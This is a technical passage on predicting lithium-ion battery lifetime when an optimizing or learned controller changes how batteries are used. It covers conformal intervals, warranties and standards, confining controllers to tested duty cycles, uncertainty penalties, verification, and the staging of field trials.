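A lifetime forecast often comes with an interval, such as 12 to 18 years, but most methods for calculating it assume that the new use resembles the tests. In the bootstrap, a common method, an engineer repeatedly draws a sample from the tested cells, with some cells appearing more than once, refits the formula and records the predicted life. The spread of predictions shows how much the result depends on which cells were tested.

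Every round uses the same formula, so the spread doesn't account for the formula being wrong. The hypothetical cell from earlier loses electrode material unnoticed. Every refit to clean data from before the knee would predict about twice that cell's true life, with almost no spread.

Pregowska and Marynowicz (2026), in *Continuous ageing trajectory representations for knee-aware lifetime prediction of lithium-ion batteries*, use disagreement among the models in an ensemble as a warning of extrapolation. One of their ensembles is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that each train on a different sample of the data. Large disagreement is a good reason for caution. But each tree can only return averages of values from its training data, so the trees may all give the same wrong answer far outside that data.

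Conformal prediction gives intervals with a guarantee that holds even if the formula is wrong. The analyst sets aside $n$ cells, measures the model's error on each and sorts the errors by size. For a 90% interval, the analyst takes the error at position $0.9(n+1)$, such as the 90th smallest when $n = 99$, and extends the interval by that amount on each side of a new prediction. The interval will contain the true value at least 90% of the time, as long as the new cases come from the same population as the cells set aside.

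A controller's choices break this condition. Suppose, as in the optimizer's-curse example, that all schedules cause the same wear and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed. A 90% interval misses the truth on the low side for 5% of schedules. If the controller picks the lowest predicted wear out of $n$ schedules, the interval contains the true wear with a probability of about

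$$0.95^n$$

This is 60% for 10 schedules and 0.6% for 100. Real errors are correlated, so the drop would be smaller, but the stated 90% no longer applies to the chosen schedule.

There is a partial remedy if the mix of duty cycles changes in a known way. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) gives more weight to the errors from cases that have become more common. The weight is the ratio

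$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of duty cycle $x$ before and after the change. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) calls this a somewhat restricted case, because the analyst must know the change. For a duty cycle that could never have appeared in the tests, $p_{\text{old}}$ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so reweighting the old errors cannot help.

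The standard correction also assumes that the new inputs don't depend on the training data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) explains. An optimizing controller violates this assumption because it chooses its schedules using a model fitted to those data. *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022) studies the same situation in protein design and extends the method to it. The extension still requires the relationship between inputs and outcomes to stay fixed. In a battery, that relationship can change if the recorded inputs leave out something important, such as the order of loads.

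### What do warranties and standards promise?

A battery warranty usually promises a minimum capacity after a number of years if the owner meets certain conditions of use. For the Powerwall 2, a home battery, Tesla promised 70% of capacity after ten years. Owners who used it only to store their own solar power or as a backup could cycle it without limit. For other uses, Tesla also capped the total energy at the equivalent of roughly 2,800 full cycles, or about three every four days. This difference is reasonable because the sun limits a solar battery to about one cycle a day, while trading software can cycle it whenever prices make it worthwhile.

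A warranty is a promise of compensation, so a manufacturer can offer ten years without expecting every battery to last that long. According to Sulzer and colleagues, the laboratory-based models behind warranties have typically not been validated beyond the warranty period or for other kinds of use. An owner should therefore not treat the warranty as a forecast of battery life under a new duty cycle.

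Warranty conditions may not keep a controller within the range of the test data either, because an optimizer will do anything they allow if it is profitable. A yearly cap on energy does not limit the hours a battery spends full. A 50% cap on the average state of charge would let the battery spend half the year full and the other half empty.

Standards mostly specify how to test a battery. IEC 61427-2, an international standard for grid-connected batteries, has separate endurance tests for frequency regulation, load following, peak shaving and shifting solar power to later hours. These tests are much closer to real service than constant cycling, but none of them alone covers the duty of a battery whose controller switches between these services from hour to hour. The EU's 2023 battery regulation requires manufacturers of electric-car batteries and larger industrial batteries to document the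 expected lifetime under the conditions the battery was designed for, and to state the charge and discharge rates and the depth of discharge used in the cycle-life test.

For electric cars, the United Nations' Global Technical Regulation No. 22 sets minimum levels of 80% after five years or 100,000 kilometres and 70% after eight years or 160,000 kilometres. It also covers cars used to sell power to the grid, by converting the energy they supply into virtual kilometres. A car that supplies 10 kilowatt-hours a day and uses 0.16 kilowatt-hours per kilometre adds about 22,800 virtual kilometres a year. Like the linear ageing models described earlier, the conversion counts only energy, so the result is the same whether the battery was kept full or almost empty while waiting for high prices.

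### What should a lifetime specification state?

For a battery under an optimizing controller, a lifetime in years means little without the conditions behind it. A useful specification would state:

- the capacity at which life ends, and the temperature and C-rate of the test that measures it;
- the life in both years and equivalent full cycles, and whether the promise ends when the battery reaches either limit;
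- the tested combinations of temperature, charging and discharging rate, depth of discharge, resting charge and length of rest, because a separate range for each would hide the gaps;
- whether the tests included changing schedules, current pulses and different orders of loads;
- the number of cells, the length of the longest test and the largest capacity loss measured, which together show how much of the lifetime is extrapolation;
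- the ageing mechanisms in the model, those it leaves out, and the conditions in which a missing one could take over;
- the model's errors on held-out operating regimes, for rankings and absolute lives separately, and the range of predictions from rival models;
- the version of the controller, its objective and its price of wear, and which changes to them require a new lifetime estimate;
- how many hours a year the controller may operate outside the tested combinations, and who pays if the battery wears out early as a result.

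## How can a controller be confined to well-tested use?

A rule about hours spent outside the tested combinations is useful only if software can check a schedule against those combinations before the battery runs it. Methods range from simple limits on current and temperature to statistical guarantees for a learned controller.

### Fixed limits

The simplest rule gives each quantity its own permitted range. A controller might have to keep the state of charge between 10% and 90%, the current below 1C and the temperature between 15 °C and 35 °C. *Risk-aware stochastic scheduling of multi-market energy storage systems* (2025) also caps a battery's cycles per year. Such limits keep the controller away from extremes that no test covered, and they need very little computation. *Computationally Tractable Battery Degradation Models for Optimization and Control* (Choi, Tamrakar and colleagues, 2026)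 names conservative constraints as the alternative when accurate physics-based models are too slow for real-time control.

However, limits on single quantities don't rule out untested combinations. Suppose a laboratory tests fast shallow cycles (2C and 10% depth) and slow deep ones (0.2C and 90% depth). Limits taken from these data allow currents up to 2C and depths up to 90%, so they permit a cycle of 90% depth at 2C, which the laboratory didn't test. Each charge in that cycle lasts 27 minutes, compared with three minutes in the fast shallow test. Heat and differences in lithium concentration have nine times as long to build up, so the shallow test provides little information about how the fast deep cycle ages a cell.

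Real test programmes have similar gaps. *Data-driven nonparametric Li-ion battery ageing model* (Lucu, Martinez-Laserna and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2020) used 122 cells cycled under 34 sets of constant conditions. The tests covered three temperatures (25 °C, 35 °C and 45 °C), seven cycle depths from 10% to 100%, and seven pairs of charging and discharging rates from C/3 to 2C. But the tests varied the rates only at 80% depth, and used 2C only at 35 °C. Leaving aside the average state of charge, they covered 26 of the 3 × 7 × 7 = 147 possible combinations. Limits set at the extremes of the data allow all 147, including full cycles that charge at 2C and 25 °C. This matters because the cells charged at 2C aged faster, and plating made some cells in the programme lose capacity suddenly.

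An optimizer can easily end up in such a gap. In *Modeling Design and Control Problems Involving Neural Network Surrogates*, Yang, Balaprakash and Leyffer (2021) trained a neural network to predict a car engine's emissions from its fuel injection, speed and compression ratio. They then searched for the settings with the lowest emissions, limiting each input to its range in the training data. The optimizer chose a combination of settings unlike any in the data, for which the network predicted negative emissions. That error was obvious because emissions can't be negative, but an ageing model that predicts 1.5% wear a year instead of 3% is wrong in a way that nobody would notice from the prediction alone.

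Engineers can also let a limit vary with the battery's charge or temperature. In *Battery Degradation-Aware Current Derating*, Schimpe, Barreras and colleagues (2021) did this using the ageing model that Schimpe helped develop in 2018. Their software runs the model in advance for each combination of charge, temperature and current, and stores the highest values that keep predicted wear below a chosen rate. For calendar ageing, they chose the rate at 40 °C and half charge, 0.0002% of capacity an hour or about 1.75% a year. A nearly empty battery may therefore reach the safety limit of 60 °C, while a full one has to stay below 40 °C. The permitted charging current falls steeply at low temperatures.

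In a simulation of a home battery kept outdoors in Berlin, the battery lasted 65% longer than with the manufacturer's fixed limits. It delivered 49% more energy over its life, but about 9% less each year. One of the limits, which reduced the discharge current in hot weather, did slight harm when used alone, probably because it kept the battery hot and full for longer.

The same ageing model, which has no path dependence, set the limits and scored the result. These limits confine the controller to use with low *predicted* wear, which may still include use that nobody has tested. If the model underestimates the damage from some combination, the limit there will be too loose.

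### A boundary around whole duty cycles

A boundary can also be based directly on the tests. Engineers describe every tested duty cycle with the same list of numbers, called features, such as its depth, charging rate, temperature, resting charge and pulse frequency. Before the controller uses a new schedule, the software calculates its distance from the nearest tested duty cycle:

$$d(x) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - t_{ij}}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

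Here $x_j$ is feature $j$ of the new schedule, $t_{ij}$ is the same feature of tested duty cycle $i$, and $s_j$ is the size of change in that feature that engineers consider important. The controller may use the schedule only if $d$ is below a threshold, such as 1.

For the laboratory with the fast shallow and slow deep tests, $s$ could be 20 percentage points for depth and 0.5C for the rate. The software would then reject a cycle of 90% depth at 2C, because it is 4.0 units from the fast shallow test and 3.6 from the slow deep one. It would accept a cycle of 85% depth at 0.3C, which is only 0.32 units from the slow deep test.

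Another common boundary is the convex hull, which contains every weighted average of the tested points:

$$x = \sum_i w_i\, t_i, \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

These conditions are linear, so an optimizer can satisfy them while it searches, instead of discarding schedules afterwards. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) uses the hull as a "trust region" that the optimizer may not leave. The paper also mentions an ellipsoid that follows the spread of the data. When Yang and colleagues restricted their engine to the hull, the negative emissions disappeared and the solutions looked like the training data.

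The hull can be far smaller than the box formed by separate limits on each condition. If a laboratory varies $k$ conditions one at a time, up and down from a central point, the hull of its tests fills $1/k!$ of the box, which is half for two conditions, a sixth for three and 1/720 for six. In Lucu and colleagues' data, the hull excludes full cycles at 2C, because every cell cycled at 100% depth was charged at C/3.

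But a hull also includes any gaps between the tests. At 35 °C, some of these cells charged at 2C with 80% depth and others at C/3 with 20% depth. The midpoint, about 1.2C with 50% depth, is inside the hull, although no cell in the programme charged faster than C/3 at any depth except 80%. The distance rule would probably reject this point. *Obey validity limits of data-driven models* (2020) proposes looking first for holes or separate clusters in the data and, if there are any, training a classifier to recognise the region the data occupy. The resulting boundary follows the data more closely but makes the optimization problem harder to solve.

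#### Which features?

A boundary around well-tested use can only separate uses that differ in the features it includes. In *Standard battery energy storage system profiles*, Kucevic, Tepe and colleagues (2020) simulated grid, industrial and household batteries and described their use with six features: equivalent full cycles, efficiency, cycle depth, rest periods, the number of switches between charging and discharging, and the energy that passes between switches. These features separate the applications well, with equivalent full cycles alone ranging from 19 to 282 a year. But the list was designed for comparing applications, and it leaves out temperature and the charge level at rest. A battery that rests full and one that rests nearly empty could therefore look almost identical. Without pulse frequency as a feature, the boundary would also fail to distinguish pulsed from steady charging,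 despite the large differences that Frenander and colleagues measured.

But adding every feature that might matter makes the check too strict. If a schedule differs from the nearest test by half a unit in each of four features, its distance is 1. With 16 features, the distance is 2, and soon no schedule the controller could choose will pass. Engineers have to choose a short list of features and justify it from the known ageing mechanisms.

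The controller cannot set some features, such as the weather. *Mixed-Integer Optimization with Constraint Learning* (2021) recommends defining the hull with these conditions as well as the decisions, because the decisions covered by data vary with the conditions. According to the paper, this sometimes leaves too little data, and the hull then has to use the decisions alone. A cold spell can take a battery outside the tests whatever the controller does, since even resting is a kind of use. The operator then needs a fallback, such as resting the battery at low charge until it warms up.

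#### Over what period?

Features also depend on the period over which the software calculates them. Yearly averages are too coarse, for the same reason that a cap on the average state of charge is a weak warranty condition. Checking each day separately avoids this but ignores the order of the days. Every day of a cold winter and a hot summer could resemble some test, even if no tested cell has gone through a cold winter followed by a hot summer.

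One of Lucu and colleagues' cells suggests that this matters in practice. Its cycling depth, charge level, currents and temperature changed from month to month, and a model fitted to tests under constant conditions mispredicted its capacity by 3.8% on average. The error was 1.5% for another cell, in which only the temperature varied. The model overestimated the first cell's ageing mainly because a period of cycling at 100% depth did less damage than the same depth had done in the constant tests. This is only one cell, and the researchers say the result needs checking.

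Using several periods would be sensible, perhaps minutes for current and temperature, a day for cycles and rests, and a season for the order of loads, but the tests contain fewer examples of longer periods. For example, a cell cycled for a year provides 365 one-day examples to compare with but only one year-long example.

### A price on uncertainty

A boundary treats a schedule just inside it as safe and one just outside as forbidden. A more gradual method is to add a charge for uncertainty, so that the controller minimises

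$$\hat Q(x) + \lambda\,\sigma(x)$$

where $\hat Q(x)$ is the predicted capacity loss for schedule $x$, $\sigma(x)$ is the standard deviation of that prediction, and $\lambda$ sets how cautious the controller is. In a controller that also counts revenue, this sum replaces $Q_{\text{loss}}$ in the objective.

Suppose schedule A is similar to the laboratory tests, and the model predicts a loss of 2.0% a year with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Schedule B charges hard in the cold, where there are few data, and the model predicts a loss of 1.6% a year with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

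| $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | B |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 | tie |
| 2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | A |

The choice changes at $\lambda = 1$. Above that, B's lower predicted wear no longer makes up for its uncertainty.

Now suppose the standard deviation comes from an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same data, and none of them includes plating. Their predictions for B will then be close together, with a standard deviation of perhaps only 0.15. At $\lambda = 2$, B scores 1.9 and the controller chooses it. Only a $\lambda$ above 8 would prevent this, and the data give no reason to set it that high.

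#### What offline reinforcement learning has found

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on recorded data, without trying anything on the real machine. Penalties of this kind are common there and go by the name of pessimism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form as

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where $r$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $u$ is the model's uncertainty about the result. An algorithm that can experiment usually does the opposite and raises the value of uncertain actions, because trying them yields information. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this is counterproductive offline, since the algorithm can't collect the information and simply becomes overconfident about actions with little data. With pessimism, according to *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025),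 an algorithm can compete with any policy that the data cover well. It has no such guarantee against a better policy that the data don't cover.

The penalty depends on a good estimate of uncertainty. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested one such estimate, the disagreement among five predictors, which a published model of a four-legged robot uses as its penalty. Disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but the errors were much larger than it implied. If the estimate were accurate and the errors normally distributed, 68% of the true values would lie within one standard deviation of the prediction, but only 4.6% did. For normally distributed errors, this would mean that the true standard deviation was about 17 times the stated one.

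Part of the reason is that all five predictors received their average prediction as input at every step, which kept them from drifting apart. Letting each continue from its own predictions raised the figure to 33%. The predictors also share most of their network, so they can disagree only about what the shared part represents. Singh studied one robot and one dataset and did not train a policy, so the effect on a controller's choices is unknown. A larger $\lambda$ can correct an estimate that is too small by a constant factor, but not one that is accurate near the data and far too small elsewhere.

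Battery models show the same overconfidence. In *Predicting Battery Capacity Fade Using Probabilistic Machine Learning Models* (2024), the most accurate model gave uncertainty bounds that were too narrow. Lucu and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a method that bases each prediction on similar tested cases and widens its uncertainty bounds as those cases become less similar. Its 95% intervals contained only about 75% of the measured capacities, though about 90% over short periods. The researchers suspect that errors accumulate as the model adds each prediction to the last.

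The Gaussian process also shows how uncertainty can stay low in an untested region. Its standard deviation rose as expected away from the tested temperatures and depths. But an early version was trained only on cells charged at C/3, so the researchers made its predictions independent of charging rate. It would have given the same prediction, with the same uncertainty, for charging at 2C. After they added data from the cell with changing conditions, the model showed a strong effect of charging rate, and its intervals rightly widened at around 1C. The researchers had also removed sudden capacity drops from the data before fitting, so even the full model's uncertainty doesn't include the risk of such a drop.

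Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that penalties need careful tuning, and *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) reports that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often make the policy worse. *UNIQ* (2026) uses conformal calibration to adjust the amount of caution, which helps if the calibration data resemble the controller's future choices. To tune $\lambda$ for a battery, an operator would need the missing data on wear under schedules unlike those tested.

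#### Too little caution and too much

Even if uncertainty is estimated perfectly, charging the controller for it does not prevent it from choosing an uncertain option. At £50,000 per point of capacity and $\lambda = 2$, B's uncertainty costs £50,000 a year, and the controller will still choose B if electricity prices make it profitable enough. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), on robots controlled from camera images, found such a penalty insufficient for safety, although a policy trained without any penalty did nothing useful.

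One remedy is to combine the price with a boundary. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a penalty of the form

$$\Gamma(s,a) = \begin{cases} \beta\,u(s,a) & \text{inside the trusted region} \\ V_{\max} & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

where $\beta$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ and $V_{\max}$ is the most that a policy could possibly earn or lose. For a battery, this would mean charging for the estimated uncertainty near the tests and assuming the loss of the whole battery beyond them. The controller then relies on the uncertainty estimate only where there are data to check it.

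Pessimism can also prevent a controller from ever finding something better. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two options. The first gives a reward half the time and supplies all the data, while the second is untested. The estimated uncertainty of the second is about ten times as large, so with a high enough $\lambda$ the algorithm always picks the first, even if the second gives a reward far more often. An algorithm with no penalty tries the second option briefly and keeps whichever is better. Ni and colleagues built a practical method on this idea, which performed about as well as the leading cautious methods across 33 standard datasets and achieved the best results yet on seven of them.

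Their argument is strongest where trying an option does little harm and gives a quick result. In the example, the algorithm has 100 attempts and receives the outcome of each one immediately. A battery controller gets feedback on wear much more slowly, and it can't restore lost capacity. The case for pessimism is therefore stronger for wear than for most of the tasks in these benchmarks.

### Verifying a learned controller

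Verification checks a finished controller against a written requirement, whereas the methods so far restrict a controller while it plans. *Reinforcement Learning for Robust Ageing-Aware Control of Li-ion Battery Systems* (Coppola, Touloujian and colleagues, 2025) applies verification to charging a 5 amp-hour cell in a detailed physics-based simulator. The policy chooses a new current every 15 seconds based on the time, state of charge, voltage, temperature and previous current. Its reward rises with the charge gained and falls with capacity loss and unsafe conditions. The requirement is that the cell reaches 90% charge within 80 minutes without exceeding 4.2 volts or 45 °C.

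To check the policy, the researchers simulated 100,000 charges, each starting from a random voltage and a random temperature between 17 °C and 32 °C. The cells had 85% to 100% of their original capacity, and some of their manufacturing properties varied by up to 10%. The software reduced each charge to a string of labels, one for every 15 seconds. Each label shows which of 20 bands the state of charge is in and whether the voltage and temperature are within their limits.

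The software collects every distinct sequence of six labels and joins those that overlap into all the longer strings they can form. The result, called an abstraction, includes all the simulated charges and many that never occurred in the simulations, but it is small enough for a computer to check every possible path. If a path breaks the requirement, the starting conditions that led to it show where the policy needs more training.

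The first policy failed this check. The researchers then divided the starting conditions into eight groups by voltage and temperature and trained a separate policy for each. The combined controller passed. Its abstraction has 166 sequences, and 13 of the 100,000 charges together contain all of them, so a new charge is unlikely to contain a sequence that the software hasn't seen.

The guarantee has two layers of probability:

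$$\mathbb{P}^N\Bigl[\;\mathbb{P}\bigl(\text{a new charge fits the abstraction}\bigr) \ge 1 - \varepsilon\;\Bigr] \ge 1 - \beta$$

The inner probability concerns one new charge with random starting conditions. The outer one accounts for the chance that the $N$ simulated charges are unrepresentative. With $N = 100{,}000$, the researchers obtained $\varepsilon = 0.000444$ and $\beta = 0.000001$. So, with at least 99.9999% confidence, a new charge has at least a 99.9556% probability of meeting the requirement.

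This guarantee is much stronger than a good average score, and it holds for any distribution of starting conditions, as long as new charges come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If some cases become up to ten times as common in service, the chance of failure could rise tenfold, to 0.44%. The guarantee doesn't cover a charge that starts at 5 °C, because no simulated charge started at that temperature.

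Coppola and colleagues compared the controller with standard charging, which holds the current at 3.5 amps until the cell reaches 4.2 volts and then holds the voltage. Standard charging takes about 77 minutes and reduces the cell's capacity by 0.47 milliamp-hours. At that rate, the cell would lose 20% of its capacity after roughly 2,100 charges. For some starting conditions, the learned controller caused about the same loss and finished up to 20 minutes sooner. For the others, the researchers describe the capacity loss as comparable to the time saved.

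The paper also mentions guarantees on the maximum rate of ageing, but the requirement it verifies includes only charge, voltage, temperature and time. Wear appears only in the reward, so the policy can accept more wear in exchange for speed. The method could probably cover wear too if a label were added for whether capacity loss has passed a limit.

Such a guarantee would still apply only to the simulator, in which film growth is the only kind of ageing. The learned controller saves time by using higher currents when the cell is nearly empty, because the simulated film grows slowly then. In a real cell, high currents can also cause cracking or plating. The simulator includes neither, so the 99.956% would stay the same even if they occurred on every charge. Coppola and colleagues say their method could use simulators with more kinds of damage, and leave experiments to future work. *Filter-Augmented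 Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (2026) includes plating in its reward, which removes one of these gaps, but the policy's training still depends on how well the simulation represents plating.

### What each method assumes and what it costs

| Method | Assumption about untested use | Revenue given up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Any combination of permitted values is acceptable | Energy outside the charge window, in every cycle |
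| Limits on combinations | The ageing model is right about each combination | About 9% of yearly energy in Schimpe and colleagues' simulation |
| Boundary on duty cycles | Ageing changes little over short distances in the chosen features | All profitable schedules outside the boundary |
| Price on uncertainty | Estimated uncertainty is high wherever the model is badly wrong | Depends on $\lambda$; can exclude better schedules entirely |
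| Verification in simulation | The simulator includes every important kind of damage | Little beyond what the requirement itself excludes |

The boundary on duty cycles is the only one of these methods that doesn't rely on a model, or an estimate of its errors, being accurate far from the test data. It is therefore the best protection against unknown ageing mechanisms, if its features capture the change in use. However, it is likely to be expensive where test data are sparse. Fixed limits also cost money, and probably account for part of the revenue gap in Reniers and colleagues' experiment.

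An operator can estimate the cost of a boundary by running the optimizer with and without it on the same prices. The difference in predicted profit will probably overstate the cost because of the optimizer's curse, so a boundary that appears to cost £30,000 a year may cost less.

An operator can also limit in advance how much reward to give up for caution. Umenberger and Rasmussen designed a second algorithm for operators who have a forecast of the price of wear but don't fully trust it. The operator chooses a number $\varepsilon$, and the algorithm guarantees a total reward within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of what following the forecast would earn. Subject to that guarantee, it protects against a wrong forecast as well as any algorithm can. It does not protect against errors in the ageing model, which the researchers take as given.

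The methods work well together because they fail in different ways. A sensible controller might keep whole duty cycles within a boundary and penalise uncertainty inside it, with fixed limits in separate protective circuits as a backup. Verification could then check, without relying on the ageing model, that the controller respects the boundary under many prices and temperatures. If a schedule outside the boundary looks very profitable, the operator can widen the boundary after measuring the wear in a trial on a few cells.

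## How can new patterns of use be tried without wearing out the fleet?

Some untested schedules are better than any tested one, so never extending the boundary of permitted use costs money every year. In an invented fleet of 100 batteries like the 5 MWh one, each percentage point of capacity a battery loses costs £50,000. If a new schedule reduces each battery's loss from 3% to 2% a year, the fleet saves £5 million a year. Trying the schedule on four batteries, each allowed to lose at most 0.5 points, costs up to £100,000 in wear. Ten such trials would cost up to £1 million, so the search would pay for itself even if nine of the ten schedules failed.

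Trying each new schedule on the whole fleet would be much riskier. A schedule that wears the batteries at 14% a year instead of 3% would cost £55 million in the first year.

### From the bench to the fleet

The controller can search beyond its boundary in simulation and propose a few schedules. The operator runs each one first on spare cells in a laboratory, then on a few batteries in service, and finally on the fleet. The table gives one possible plan, with illustrative numbers.

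| Stage | Units on the new schedule | What it can reveal | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 16 spare cells | Wear inside the cells | Wear is clearly higher than on the present schedule, or the voltage curves change differently |
| Field | 4 batteries | Effects of weather, cooling and whole packs | The trial has used up its allowance of wear, or a second measurement confirms an alarm |
| Fleet | 10%, then 30%, then all | Rare faults and differences between sites | The bench cells reach a knee, or the controller leaves the conditions of the trial |

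In the first two stages, the operator should keep an equal number of units on the present schedule for comparison. Units should be assigned to the two groups at random, so that a difference in age or climate isn't mistaken for an effect of the schedule.

Bench tests come first because the operator can wear out a spare cell completely without harming the fleet. But a bench test of cells misses much of what goes wrong in service. Masse (2026), in *Public Battery Field Data*, notes that only 3 of 26 grid-storage failures with a known cause began in the cells. The rest came from control systems or from equipment such as cabling, cooling and fire suppression. These figures cover failures rather than gradual wear, but a schedule with sharper current peaks also strains cables and cooling more.

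Bench schedules also tend to be simpler than real ones. *Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (2026) compares current records from several laboratory tests and vehicles and finds that their structure differs even after scaling. A bench trial should therefore replay the controller's actual output, including its rests and short pulses.

### Which test should come next?

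Statistical theory can help choose tests. Suppose wear rises in a straight line with charging current, and a laboratory has 20 cells to measure the slope. If $x_i$ is the current for cell $i$, on a scale from −1 to 1, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurements, the variance of the estimated slope is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

With ten cells at each end of the range, the sum is 20. With four cells at each of five evenly spaced currents, it is only 10, so that design would need 40 cells for the same precision. Testing only the ends is therefore optimal, but only if the relationship is a straight line. If plating begins halfway along the range, tests at the two ends can't show where it starts.

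For more complicated models, the best tests depend on the coefficients they are meant to measure. Two companies and a university in Munich therefore ran their tests in two stages of about a year each, ageing 279 commercial cells under 71 sets of conditions. In the first stage, they assumed no knowledge of how the cells age. They stored some cells under 11 combinations of temperature and charge, and cycled others under 25 sets of conditions chosen by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads tests evenly over the range of each condition.

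In the second stage, the researchers used a semi-empirical model and the first-stage results to calculate which tests would most reduce the uncertainty in particular coefficients. They chose four storage tests to measure the effect of temperature and twelve cycling tests to measure the effect of current. For comparison, they added seven storage tests and twelve cycling tests chosen without the model.

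Schaeufl, Bohlen and Palm (2025) report in *Evaluation of Optimal Experimental Design applied to real-world Li-ion Battery Aging Study* that the model-based tests significantly reduced the uncertainty of critical coefficients for calendar ageing, but had limitations for cycle ageing, which is more complex. Simulation had suggested that a larger gain was possible. *Multi-Stage Optimal Experimental Design and Setup Strategies in Absence of System Pre-Knowledge* reports that, in a simulated study of calendar ageing, a multi-stage design gave a 92% lower standard deviation than a single-stage design, or reached similar confidence in 32% of the time the single-stage design needed.

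Real cells may not follow the equations assumed in simulation. In the first stage of the real campaign, cells stored above 80% charge aged in a way the model could not represent, so the researchers left that range out of the second stage's storage tests. Leaving it out makes sense for estimating the model's coefficients, but an operator worried about ageing mechanisms missing from the model would want more tests above 80%.

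The best design also depends on the kind of model. Kröger, Maisel and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing experimental designs for parameterizing semi-empirical and deep learning-based lithium-ion battery aging*, compared six designs on real cells. For a semi-empirical model, three designs needed only half as many test points as the full grid for similar accuracy. A deep-learning model did best with the full grid. Dropping uninformative tests early worked better for this model, and the researchers could exclude up to half of the cells after 100 equivalent full cycles without reducing its accuracy. But such a rule could drop a cell that would have developed a knee later.

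Another approach is to test where a model is least certain. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation*, trained a model on public data from small cells and used it to predict the lives of 123 large ones. Their algorithm repeatedly picked the most informative cells to test, and used data from only the first 50 cycles of 51% of the large cells. The average error in predicted cycle life was 7.2%, and the researchers estimate that the evaluation would take 33 days instead of 1,333. The battery company Farasis Energy USA funded the work and supplied the cells, according to the University of Michigan's *AI tool predicts battery cycle life with just a few days data* (2026).

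A prediction with an error of 7.2% would easily distinguish a loss of 2% a year from one of 3%. But the study tested new cell designs under fixed protocols, and a schedule that changes with electricity prices may be harder to predict. An operator should probably test most of the cells on schedules that the controller proposes, and some under similar conditions chosen without any model.

### How long does a trial take?

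The waiting time depends on the difference the operator wants to detect and on how much the units vary. Let two groups of $n$ units lose capacity at rates that differ by $\Delta r$ points a year. If the measured losses within a group have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points, the difference between the group averages reaches three standard errors after

$$t = \frac{3\,\sigma}{\Delta r}\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}\ \text{years}$$

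For example, with rates of 2% and 3% a year and a $\sigma$ of 0.5 points, the trial takes about 13 months with four units per group and about 6 months, roughly half as long, with 16.

Repeated measurements help only with part of the variation. If each unit has $m$ independent measurements,

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_{\text{unit}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{m}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{unit}}$ is the real difference between units and $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is the error of one measurement. Values of 0.3 and 0.4 points give the 0.5 used above. Measuring each unit four times cuts the wait with four units from 13 months to about 9, but even perfect measurements would leave it at almost 8.

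Cary and Bokor (2026), in *A Repeated Measurements Approach to SoH Battery Modelling of Cyclic Aged Data*, fitted a model that separates these two sources of variation. They had data on ten cells, two at each of five charging currents, with a capacity test every 50 cycles. At one current the two cells differed so much that they excluded one as an outlier. With only two cells, it is hard to say which one was unusual, no matter how often they are measured.

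Real differences between cells also tend to grow with age, according to *Estimation of Li-ion degradation test sample sizes required to understand cell-to-cell variability* (Dechent, Greenbank and colleagues, 2021). If the units' own ageing rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points a year, the spread grows as fast as the difference between the groups, so the trial needs at least five units per group however long it runs. Dechent and colleagues estimate that ageing models with one, two or three coefficients need at least 9, 11 or 13 cells per test condition, respectively. Most ageing studies use one to three cells per condition.

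### A budget for wear

A field trial must also end before it does too much damage. If the operator allows a loss of $B$ points and the worst plausible rate is $r_{\max}$ points a year, the longest safe trial is

$$t_{\max} = \frac{B}{r_{\max}}$$

Reniers and colleagues found that cells on a revenue-only schedule lost about 14% of their capacity in a year, so that rate is a reasonable worst case for an untested schedule. If the first trial is allowed to reduce capacity by 0.5 percentage points, it lasts 0.5/14 of a year, or about 13 days.

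A 13-day trial is too short to learn much from capacity alone. By its end, a battery losing 14% a year is only about 0.4 points behind one losing 3%. With a $\sigma$ of 0.5 points, detecting that difference at three standard errors takes 30 units per group. The bench trial is therefore essential, because it can lower the worst plausible rate of loss before any battery in service is at risk. If the bench results rule out losses above 4% a year, the same budget allows a field trial of about 46 days.

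The formula assumes a steady rate. Under the square-root law, a new battery that loses 14% in its first year loses the first 0.5 percentage points within half a day. A battery that has already lost 5% takes about ten days to lose another 0.5 points. The operator should therefore calculate the budget from the ageing curve of the units in the trial, and avoid using brand-new batteries.

### Trying schedules while results are late

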